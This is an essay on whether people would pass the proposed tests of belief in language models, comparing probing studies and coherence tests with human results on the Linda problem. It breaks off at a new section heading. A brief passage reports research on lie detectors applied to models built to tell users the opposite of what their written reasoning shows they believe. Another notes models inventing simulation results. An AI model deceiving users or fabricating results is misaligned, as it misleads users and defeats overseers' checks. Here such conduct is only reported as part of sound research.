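# Would people pass the tests of belief proposed for language models?

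## The tests proposed for model belief, and why people enter the comparison

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Developers train the program on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal settings to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. ChatGPT is the best-known model trained this way.

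People who use large language models (LLMs) readily say that a model "believes" something, but whether they are right to is disputed. In philosophy, to believe something is roughly to take it to be true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains, and most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. This definition does not require consciousness. Even so, sceptics such as the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argue that a bare language model only predicts sequences of words and so does not track truth at all. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet they came to track the truth, at least in some domains.

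If that answer is right, model belief is largely an empirical question, and researchers have proposed tests for it. Roughly, the tests require a model's answers to be consistent with one another, stay the same when a question is reworded, and guide what the model does. But decades of psychological research show that people do badly on much the same requirements, and hardly anyone concludes that people have no beliefs.

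### Looking inside a model

Economists have good ways of measuring a person's credence, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. One is to pay for forecasts. Suppose someone announces a credence *x* in some claim and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. If the person's real credence is *p*, the expected payment is highest exactly when *x* = *p*, which gives the person a reason to answer honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. They add that its behaviour gives an interpreter much less evidence than a human life does. But researchers have a complete record of the model's internal activity, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there.

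The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. The model represents each token in a sentence as a long list of numbers, which it recomputes at each of its several dozen layers. A researcher feeds the model sentences known to be true or false, records the numbers at the end of each sentence, and trains the probe to sort the true from the false using only those numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim they are considering.

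*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a powerful enough probe would find "truth" in any set of numbers. When the model's settings were scrambled at random, the probes did little better than guessing, but on the trained model they separated true from false statements about animals perfectly. So the probes detect something that the model acquired in training. The requirements below are meant to determine whether it is belief.

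### Four requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein list four things an internal representation must do before it deserves to be called belief-like.

**Accuracy.** The probe should label most claims correctly when the model had every chance to learn whether they are true. For example, it should label "Paris is in France" true and "Rome is the name of a country" false. The rationale is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. The requirement covers only settled matters, since there are no agreed labels for claims about free will or string theory. This restriction is a problem because many other properties coincide with truth on settled matters, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists.

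The trouble is real, as an earlier experiment by the same two philosophers showed. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on about 6,000 simple statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and the like, with impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and got 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. Then they added negations, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than tossing a coin. They trained new probes on the original versions of those same facts plus 550 negated sentences about companies, and accuracy recovered only to between 53% and 60%. Their later summary gives the drop as from over 80% to 40–60%. (A probe that simply ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%,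 so these probes were doing something murkier than that.)

Later work limits what this result shows. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated ones across six topics. The probes failed on all six with Llama-2-7B, a weak model, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model they tried. They counted anything better than chance as success, but the trend suggests that the fault lay more in the model than in the probing method. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested probes at each layer of a newer model. In the early layers, probes trained on affirmative sentences got negated ones almost exactly backwards, but by the middle layers the problem had gone. Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers, so their choice of layer probably does not explain their probes' failure,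 but the age of their model might. Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, designed a classifier to handle negation and report 94% accuracy on simple statements. The negation result is therefore weak evidence about current models, but it still shows that a probe can score over 80% while tracking something other than truth.

**Coherence.** Beliefs should be consistent, credences should obey the rules of probability, and rewording a claim should not change the belief. If the probe finds that the model believes "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should find the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein also want the representation to be "rich", meaning it extends to logical combinations. A probe that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and".

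Coherence has the advantage that nobody needs to know the right answers to check it. Collin Burns and colleagues exploited this to train a probe without any labels. They took pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation and penalised the probe by

(1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probe's outputs for the sentence and for its negation. The first term pushes the two numbers to sum to 1, and the second stops the probe from settling on one half for everything. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this on simple facts, the probes met the target almost perfectly and were right 50% to 57% of the time. Most had merely learned which sentence of each pair contained a "not". There is a general reason to expect this sort of thing. For any property *P* of a sentence *x*, the probability that *x* is true and has *P*, plus the probability that *x* is false or lacks *P*,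 equals 1. "True and widely believed" is exactly as coherent as "true".

**Uniformity.** The model should represent truth in the same way whatever the subject, so that a probe trained on cities also works on the sizes of numbers. A model would fail if, say, the same pattern of activity marked true sentences about cities and false ones about plants. The evidence is mostly unfavourable. A simple probe is a direction in the space of the model's activity, with true sentences lying further along it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compares these directions for different kinds of question in three models and finds that most pairs differ considerably. The paper counts angles as small as 60 degrees as orthogonal, which overstates the difference, but probes carried over only between tasks whose directions were aligned. Poulis and colleagues likewise found that the direction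 for simple facts emerges in earlier layers than the one for arithmetic.

It is less clear how much this matters for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meant to make the representation useful to the people studying it, and they concede that it goes against the spirit of several accounts of belief. They allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense.

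The **use** test requires that the representation help determine what the model does. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. A researcher finds the internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes it towards "false". If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was relying on the representation. Levinstein and Herrmann show why this test is needed by imagining an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips, but nobody would call those forecasts the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle does not act on them. A probe can likewise extract accurate information that the model itself does not use.

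Use is hard to test in general, because a model's behaviour also depends on its aims. A model that aims to deceive people would also do better with more true beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models built so that their written reasoning revealed that they believed the opposite of what they told the user. The detectors that relied on internal activity or output probabilities had worked on models merely instructed to lie, but did much worse on these. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still worked well, with 82% accuracy, partly because the method of choosing the models favoured beliefs that show in such reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

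Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four requirements as matters of degree. They do not expect perfect coherence from a model, and they note that people lack it too. For example, people sometimes judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. They think people are still coherent "enough" for theories of belief to be worth applying to them. They do not say how much coherence is enough, although whether a model passes can depend on it.

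### Three theories of belief

What a failed test shows depends on what belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays a certain role. For example, someone reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and stores that fact. Days later, a video about molluscs reminds them of it, and they mention it in conversation. To count as a belief, the stored fact must also be available for drawing conclusions and making plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this view. Probing looks sensible on this view because there is an inner representation to find.

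For dispositionalists, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in ways typical of that belief, such as agreeing when someone says it, being surprised if it turns out false, and relying on it when making plans. What goes on inside matters only because it produces this pattern. The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves throughout like anyone else. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is in his head. The standard difficulty is that people don't always behave in ways that match their beliefs. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to hide that opinion. Many dispositionalists therefore include dispositions to react privately, such as with silent disapproval.

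Interpretationism also starts from behaviour, but its test is how well belief explains that behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives a rough version: a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. For example, the belief that a hurricane is coming explains why someone boards up the windows, buys tinned food and rings relatives, actions that would otherwise look unrelated. One objection is that thermometers might also count as having beliefs. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Daniel Dennett, one of the view's founders, replied that attributing beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, and for a thermometer it does not.

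Interpretationism lends itself to experiment. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the culprit in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science studies. They asked 16 questions about each case, sometimes requesting a probability and sometimes requesting a decision or offering a bet. They then treated the model's credence as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity inferred from noisy answers, and tried to predict the remaining answers from that single number. They deliberately required that a higher credence always make the corresponding choice more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions usually put two cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less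 accurate for weaker models. An interpretationist can read this as evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about questions of this kind. A representationalist would want to know what produces the pattern, which Smolin and Wilder do not claim to settle.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) assessed whether language models have inner representations and dispositions to act. They found that the models' behaviour in games suggested real planning, but that the data were not decisive.

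The philosopher David Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-belief", which lets researchers study models without choosing a theory of belief. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes it is raining. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief. His paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that the systems people converse with are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and leaves open whether they also have real beliefs and desires. An engineer can then ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, and get a useful answer, without first settling what belief is. But a model whose answers are too unstable to interpret lacks quasi-beliefs as well, so someone still has to decide how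 much instability is too much.

### The parity argument

Smolin and Wilder list the usual complaints about models: they act in contradictory ways when a problem is framed differently, their statements and actions disagree, and their probabilities break the rules of probability. They observe that all of these contradictions "are present in humans". *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) makes the same comparison in a comic scene, where a speaker whose audience objects to the phrase "model beliefs" protests that people's stated probabilities break the axioms too. Neither source lays the argument out in steps.

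1. People have beliefs.
2. People fail T.
3. If passing T were necessary for having beliefs, nothing that fails T would have beliefs.
4. Therefore passing T is not necessary for having beliefs.

The argument is valid. A few philosophers, the eliminativists, would deny that people have beliefs, but defending a test is a weak reason to agree with them. If the argument's premises are true, failing T does not by itself show that a model has no beliefs. Failing T also gives no reason to think the model has beliefs, since a random number generator fails it too.

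The weak point is the premise that people fail T. It can mean that people fail T about some claims, or that they fail it about claims they believe. Only the second would refute the idea that stability is necessary for believing a particular claim. Someone who answers a question about monetary policy one way in March and another way in May may have no opinion on monetary policy, even if they have plenty of opinions about other things. Cases where someone fails the test about a claim they do believe are harder to find, and each has to be argued on its details.

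Even if the cases hold up, a defender can reply that the tests were always graded. They require only a fair amount of coherence, which people have. Herrmann and Levinstein take this position, which blocks the argument by denying that people fail the test when it is properly understood. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar position. It reports little exact coherence in models, but it treats the departures as something to measure and does not suggest giving up the framework. Philosophers have also proposed weaker standards for people, under the name of minimal rationality. The drawback of this reply is that "the model is incoherent" is not an objection until someone says how incoherent a believer may be, and the natural way to set that limit is to measure people.

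The defender can also say that people fail less often than models, or fail differently. This is a factual claim, and it could well be true of one model and false of another. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the weaker models set different thresholds for action depending on whether a decision was framed as a bet or in terms of costs, even though the stakes were equivalent. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest model. Supporting the claim also requires results from people and models who took the same test under similar conditions, and these are rarer than one would hope. If models do fail differently, their mistakes can easily seem worse than people's just because they are unfamiliar, which some researchers call anthropocentric bias.

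The reply that seems strongest to me­rit attention from both sides gives up on necessary conditions altogether and treats the test as evidence of belief. Doctors treat fever this way: it counts towards an infection, though plenty of infected people have none. The parity argument does not touch this position, but the human results still matter to it, because they affect how strong the evidence is. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that a system has beliefs by

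P(fail | has beliefs) ÷ P(fail | has no beliefs).

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of systems without beliefs fail some test. If only 5% of believers fail it, a failure cuts the odds that a system has beliefs to an eighteenth of what they were. If 80% of believers fail it, the odds hardly change. People are the believers whose failure rate we can measure, so experiments on people supply the estimate of that rate. This assumes that an artificial believer would fail about as often as a human one, which one may well doubt.

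### Behaviour, inner states and slips

Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements apply to internal representations, but most of the relevant findings about people concern behaviour (what they said, chose or signed). A person who gives incoherent answers might have a coherent inner representation and express it badly. So the human experiments do not show that people would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's tests. To find that out, someone would have to train a classifier on brain scans of people reading sentences with and without "not", and check whether it is accurate on both kinds.

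A model may answer questions about negated sentences correctly even when a probe fails on those sentences, so the probe's failure is not comparable to a person's wrong answer. Asking models questions and scoring their answers, as Smolin and Wilder did, allows a cleaner comparison. The results bear directly on belief if dispositionalism or interpretationism is true, but for a representationalist they are indirect evidence about the model's internal representations.

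Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how well the ability shows on a given occasion. Someone can therefore have an ability and still give a wrong answer, as when an adult who can multiply two-digit numbers gets 17 × 24 wrong with a radio on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about dispositions: "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, provided there are conditions under which she would run one. Similarly, anyone who attributes a failure to performance should say under what conditions the person would succeed, such as with more time or a pencil and paper, and ideally show that they do. A model's failures can be attributed to performance too, if the same requirement is met.

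## The Linda problem: probability judgments that break the rules

Psychologists have been testing whether people's credences are coherent since at least the 1970s, and their best-known test concerns an imaginary woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which of two statements was more probable:

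- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Of these students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Their answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For any A and B, P(A and B) cannot be greater than P(A). This is the conjunction rule, and breaking it is known as the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman had written the description to fit a feminist and not a bank teller, but the size of the effect surprised them. When they hid the two statements in a list of eight, 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science still ranked the feminist bank teller higher, despite having taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics. To make the rule more obvious, they changed the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist, but 57% still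 rated the longer one as more likely. When people were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the longer one. The lowest error rate was 36%, among social science graduate students with statistical training who rated the two statements side by side.

In another version, separate groups rated one statement each on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 3.3 for the bank teller and 4.5 for the feminist bank teller. This design removes the worry that seeing both statements together changes how people read the shorter one. But because each person rated only one statement, the conflict is between the answers of different, though similar, people.

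The result that bears most directly on belief comes from 103 practising physicians. One problem described a woman with a blood clot in her lungs after gallbladder surgery and asked them to rank her possible symptoms by probability, including shortness of breath, which is typical of such clots, and partial paralysis, which is very unusual. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. It would be odd to say that these doctors had no opinion about what a lung clot does to a patient. So this looks like the kind of case the parity argument needs, where people fail a test of coherence about matters on which they do have beliefs.

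### Did people misunderstand the question?

In everyday speech, "probable" can mean something like "plausible". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that most people reasonably read the word that way in the Linda problem. The paper draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that listeners normally assume a speaker's remarks are relevant. If the question is about mathematical probability, the description of Linda is irrelevant, because the shorter statement is at least as probable whatever she is like. A cooperative listener will therefore look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant.

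To check, they gave 18 students in Munich the Linda problem and then asked them to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary participant who didn't know it. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule, and twelve of those offered no mathematical paraphrase. In a further study, students first rated how typical Linda was of each category, a task that made the description relevant. Violations in the probability question that followed fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud.

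Asking about numbers of people produced the largest change. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students how many of 200 women fitting Linda's description were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. None of the students broke the rule. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also report that, in Tversky and Kahneman's own work on a health question, violations fell from 58% to 25% when participants were asked about frequencies.

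If Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right, many of the original answers did not report credences, so they don't show that people's credences were incoherent. But this can't be the whole explanation. The betting version of the problem did not use the word "probable", and neither did a game that Tversky and Kahneman ran with dice. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and players won $25 if the sequence they had picked turned up within 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which can never appear without the shorter one. Of the students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence. Among the physicians, 60 of the 62 who answered a follow-up question said they had taken each symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, not necessarily the only one, as the researchers intended.

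Hertwig also suspected that the word "and" was ambiguous, since "We invited friends and colleagues" does not mean that every guest was both. He and Kahneman agreed to run joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, which they called an adversarial collaboration. They published the results as *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, bank tellers "and" feminists, or bank tellers "and are" feminists. Hertwig thought "and are" would remove the ambiguity. The experiments differed in how many unrelated categories, such as schoolteachers, each person also judged. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study online with 1,032 people and no unrelated categories.

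| Average estimate out of 100 people like Linda | Bank tellers | Joined by "and" | Joined by "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, one unrelated category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, no unrelated categories | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, five unrelated categories, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, no unrelated categories | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's phrase removed the effect in one of the three original experiments, and the two sides still disagreed at the end. The much larger replication found the effect with both phrases, so ambiguity about "and" probably doesn't cause it.

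Both studies also used a second character, James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. People estimated how many men like him were Republicans, or Republicans and artists. In 2001 the results for James varied between experiments. In 2021 there was no effect. The average estimate was 18.4 for Republicans and about 15 for Republicans who were also artists, which is correctly lower. So the Linda effect is real, but it does not occur with every character sketch, and anyone who estimates human incoherence from Linda alone will overestimate it.

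The error rate also falls when people can win money for the right answer or discuss the question with others. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the two-option version to students in California. Among those working alone with no prize, 58% got it wrong, well below the original 85%. A $4 prize for the right answer lowered this to 33%. When students could discuss the question in groups of three, the rates were 26% without the prize and 10% with it. Deleting the word "single" from Linda's description also lowered the rate for unpaid individuals, from 58% to 36%.

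These errors may be slips of performance, since people make fewer of them when they are paid a few dollars, can talk to someone, or are asked about numbers of people. Still, a third of the students who were paid and worked alone got the problem wrong. The figure for groups is also ambiguous, because one student who sees the point can explain it to the other two. That shows that people accept the rule once they hear it, but not that they had been following it all along.

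### Coherent credences with noise on top

Tversky and Kahneman explained the fallacy by proposing that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller, and the average rankings for probability and resemblance were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98). But people also commit the fallacy where resemblance gives little help. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) cites experiments in which people committed it about imaginary aliens, and about pairs of facts concerning two different people, where there is no single person whose resemblance they could judge.

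Costello and Watts propose instead that people do follow the rules of probability but make random mistakes when consulting their memories. Suppose someone estimates the chance of rain by recalling a large number of days and counting the wet ones. A proportion *p* of the days were wet, and the person misreads each day with probability *d*. On average, *p*(1 − *d*) of the days are wet and counted as wet, and (1 − *p*)*d* are dry but counted as wet. The average estimate is the sum of the two:

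(1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

If *d* is 0.1, a true proportion of 0.9 comes out as 0.82 and one of 0.1 comes out as 0.18. Random misreadings therefore bias estimates towards 0.5. The table applies the formula to invented but coherent credences about the weather.

| Event | Credence | Average estimate when *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Wind | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Rain and wind | 0.20 | 0.26 |
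| Rain or wind (or both) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wind but no rain | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Four of the five estimates are wrong, yet some combinations of them come out right. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

and the estimates for rain and wind give 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.50 = 0. Each estimate contains one *d*, and here two are added and two subtracted, so they cancel. Probability theory also requires that

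P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

but this time the estimates give 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10. Two *d*s are added and only one is subtracted, which leaves exactly *d*. The account therefore predicts which sums will come to zero and how far the others will miss.

Costello and Watts tested this by asking people about Irish weather. In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events, such as "cloudy" and "cold", rating the probability of each event, of both together, and of one or the other. They broke the conjunction rule in 49% of cases, yet the sum that should be zero averaged 0.66 on a scale of 100. In the second experiment, 66 people broke the rule in 46% of cases. The sums with one *d* left over clustered around a common value, and those with two left over clustered around twice that value. People whose answers implied a larger *d* broke the rule more often (a correlation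 of 0.57).

These predictions are impressive, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Someone with no opinions who answers 50% to everything also scores zero on the first sum, and scores 0.5 on the second. A person who breaks the conjunction rule nearly every time by averaging also scores zero on the first sum. Suppose two events have probabilities 0.1 and 0.8, and the person uses weighted averages of those numbers to estimate "both" as 0.31 and "either" as 0.59. The estimate for "both" is far above 0.1, but 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.31 − 0.59 is still zero. Answers also varied widely around the mean results. In the first experiment the standard deviation of the sum was 27 points, so a typical set of four answers was far from coherent.

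*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) explains the same averages in a way that is more flattering to people. It supposes that they read their memories correctly but have only a few to go on. Suppose a visitor to a village fair wants to estimate the chance of hitting a coconut with a ball and can recall just one throw, which hit. The raw proportion is 100%, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that the next throw is certain to hit. A Bayesian starts with a prior, an assumption made before seeing any evidence about which probabilities are likely. With a suitable prior, the Bayesian's estimate is the proportion of hits after adding *β* imaginary hits and *β* imaginary misses to the count. If *β* is 1, one hit in one throw becomes two hits in three, an estimate of 67%.

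In general, *S* hits in *N* remembered throws give an estimate of (*S* + *β*) ÷ (*N* + 2*β*). If the underlying probability is *p*, then *S* averages *Np*, and the average estimate is

[*N* ÷ (*N* + 2*β*)] × *p* + *β* ÷ (*N* + 2*β*)

This is the noise formula again, with *d* equal to *β* ÷ (*N* + 2*β*). Eight memories and a *β* of 1 give a *d* of 0.1, which reproduces every number in the table above. But here the pull towards the middle is a reasonable way to allow for a small sample. It makes judgments somewhat less coherent but more accurate, provided the prior is roughly right. The two accounts differ about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given ice, and Zhu and colleagues report that their model fits people's average judgments of those better.

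Either way, a coherent credence can lie behind incoherent reports. That is a real possibility for people's judgments about the weather. Linda is harder.

### When most people make the error

Suppose someone's credence that Linda is a bank teller is 0.05 and their credence that she is a feminist bank teller is 0.04. With *d* at 0.1, the average estimates are 0.140 and 0.132. These are so close that random variation will often put individual estimates in the wrong order. But the average for "feminist bank teller" is still lower, so that estimate should come out higher at most about half the time. Noise of this kind therefore can't produce an error rate of 85% among undergraduates or 91% among physicians.

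Costello and Watts first replied that the very high rates are artificial. They noted that studies using bets, frequencies or clearer options usually find rates of around 50% or lower. But Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori argue in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality* (2016) that other experimental findings rule out noise as the explanation of the fallacy. They add that even if noise did explain it, people's judgments would still be systematically biased, so it would be odd to call them rational.

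They favour an explanation based on confirmation, which is how much a piece of evidence raises a claim's probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the description leaves the probability that Linda is a bank teller at 2% but raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.2% to 1%. The second claim is still less probable, but the description supports it far more strongly. Someone who reported how strongly the description supports each claim, instead of its probability, would reliably break the conjunction rule even without any noise in their judgments.

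To explain the high rates, Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, added the assumption that mistakes should be more likely when deciding whether a remembered case fits a conjunction, because that takes two judgments. If *d* rises from 0.10 to 0.15 for the feminist bank teller alone, the average estimate for her becomes 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.178. That is above the 0.140 for the bank teller, so the conjunction fallacy should occur more than half the time. Experiments with coloured shapes on a screen independently support the assumption. People's estimates for "red square" varied more than their estimates for "red" and were further from the truth.

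The revised account fits well overall. Costello and Watts applied it to an earlier study of ten scenarios, including Linda's, using a single noise setting throughout, and its predicted error rates differed from the real ones by an average of 4 percentage points. It does less well where people err most. In the worst case, 84% of people committed the fallacy and the model predicted 66%. They gave the less likely event an average probability of 0.21 and the conjunction 0.42, while the model predicted 0.22 for the conjunction. Something other than noise seems to be raising people's estimate of the conjunction, possibly resemblance or confirmation. So the idea that noise hides a coherent credence accounts well for people's ordinary, mild incoherence, but poorly for the cases that made the fallacy famous.

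### The same tests on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old, on Costello and Watts's sums. They asked for the probabilities of weather and political events in 2025, one at a time, and combined the answers. The sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's, with larger deviations where more *d*s are left over. Within each family, the larger model's sums deviated less. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that these models, like people in the Bayesian sampler, have a coherent underlying probability that a prior distorts when they report it. As with the human data, though, a habit of answering near 50% would produce much the same pattern.

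More recent work shows that the result depends heavily on whether a model can see its earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models' probabilities were coherent by using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5 should be willing to pay $1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models forecasting questions, such as whether a film would get at least 95% on a review site. They tested three rules: that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add to 1, that a broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one it includes, and that two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

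When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the related questions in a single dialogue, the figure fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers. The models can evidently apply the rules, but they fail to do so across conversations because nothing carries over from one to the next. Whether those conversations belong to a single believer is a separate question.

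A model that has just given an event 60% can work out that the opposite should get 40%, whatever it would have answered in a fresh conversation. A person who remembers their last answer can do the same. So coherence within a dialogue isn't a sign that the model had a coherent credence beforehand. Separate conversations are a better test of that, and they resemble the experiment in which different people rated different statements about Linda. The models do badly on them, as people did. But a Dutch book exists however small the discrepancy, so these counts don't show how large the models' errors were. To find out whether the varying answers reflect a steady credence, someone would have to estimate it from many answers, as Smolin and Wilder tried to do.

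Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update their probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. In one task, a game of Twenty Questions, they checked each model's conclusions against its own judgments of how well each answer fitted each animal. In another, set in an invented science, the model had to identify a fictional protein from a series of measurements. Without written reasoning, the models' probabilities soon differed widely from those given by Bayes' rule. By the end, the probability they gave to the right answer was at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal reasoner. With written reasoning, they got the simpler protein problems almost exactly right, and their remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors. On harder problems, which no formula solves, models that could not run code sometimes made up simulation results. Given a programming tool, Gemini wrote a real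 simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

These improvements look much like those that money and discussion produce in people. In both cases, more effort brings out an ability that quick answers hide. The effect is larger in the models, and on the simpler problems it removes nearly all of the error.

The original Linda problem is no longer much use for testing models, because so many of the books and articles they are trained on discuss it. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave it to Jev, a specialised model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev answered correctly in all 500 trials. They then gave Jev an edited version, again asking whether someone was more likely to hold a certain job or to hold that job and belong to an activist group. This time it was wrong in all 500 trials and gave the correct answer a probability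 of less than 3%.

On thirty further problems of this kind, Jev was wrong 54% of the time. It was always right on eleven of them and always wrong on nine. On two others, its accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the researchers swapped the order of the options. Random noise around a coherent credence would not produce 500 identical errors. Jev has probably learned the answer to a famous puzzle without learning the rule behind it, although the study does not prove that it memorised the item. Jev is built to answer quickly, without written reasoning, so its results are weak evidence about models that can work through a problem first.

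### What pass mark would admit people?

Most of Tversky and Kahneman's physicians would fail a test that allowed no violations of the conjunction rule. The two-option Linda problem is an even worse test of belief, because a wrong answer can count in favour of belief. Undergraduates get it wrong 85% of the time, while someone tossing a coin gets it wrong half the time. If the only alternative to a human-like believer were a coin-tosser, then by Bayes' rule a wrong answer would multiply the odds that the system has beliefs by 0.85 ÷ 0.5, or 1.7. With the error rate of the students who were paid and worked alone, the factor is about 0.66, so a wrong answer would be only weak evidence against belief.

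A usable pass mark would have to cover many items and specify the test conditions, since the share of people who make the error ranges from none to nearly all depending on the question. The Irish weather experiments are a reasonable basis for one because their topics were familiar, their items were not designed to mislead, and people answered everything in one session. Participants broke the conjunction rule on nearly half of the pairs, so a mark that the average participant would pass must allow about that many violations. The closest result for models comes from single dialogues, where Gemini and Gemma broke the rules in 10% of scenarios or fewer. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but on the available evidence these two models are more coherent than people under similar conditions. Jev, at 54%, would narrowly fail.

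Error counts also don't measure how people respond when they notice a mistake. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 24 physicians their own mistakes, none defended the answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Undergraduates generally accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract, though one, after conceding the point about Linda, added, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A standard could therefore test whether a system gives up one of two conflicting answers when it sees them together. Most people would probably pass. To test a model, researchers could show it conflicting answers it gave in separate conversations, then ask again in a new conversation to see whether the correction lasted.

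## Failing to draw obvious consequences: how much logic does belief require?

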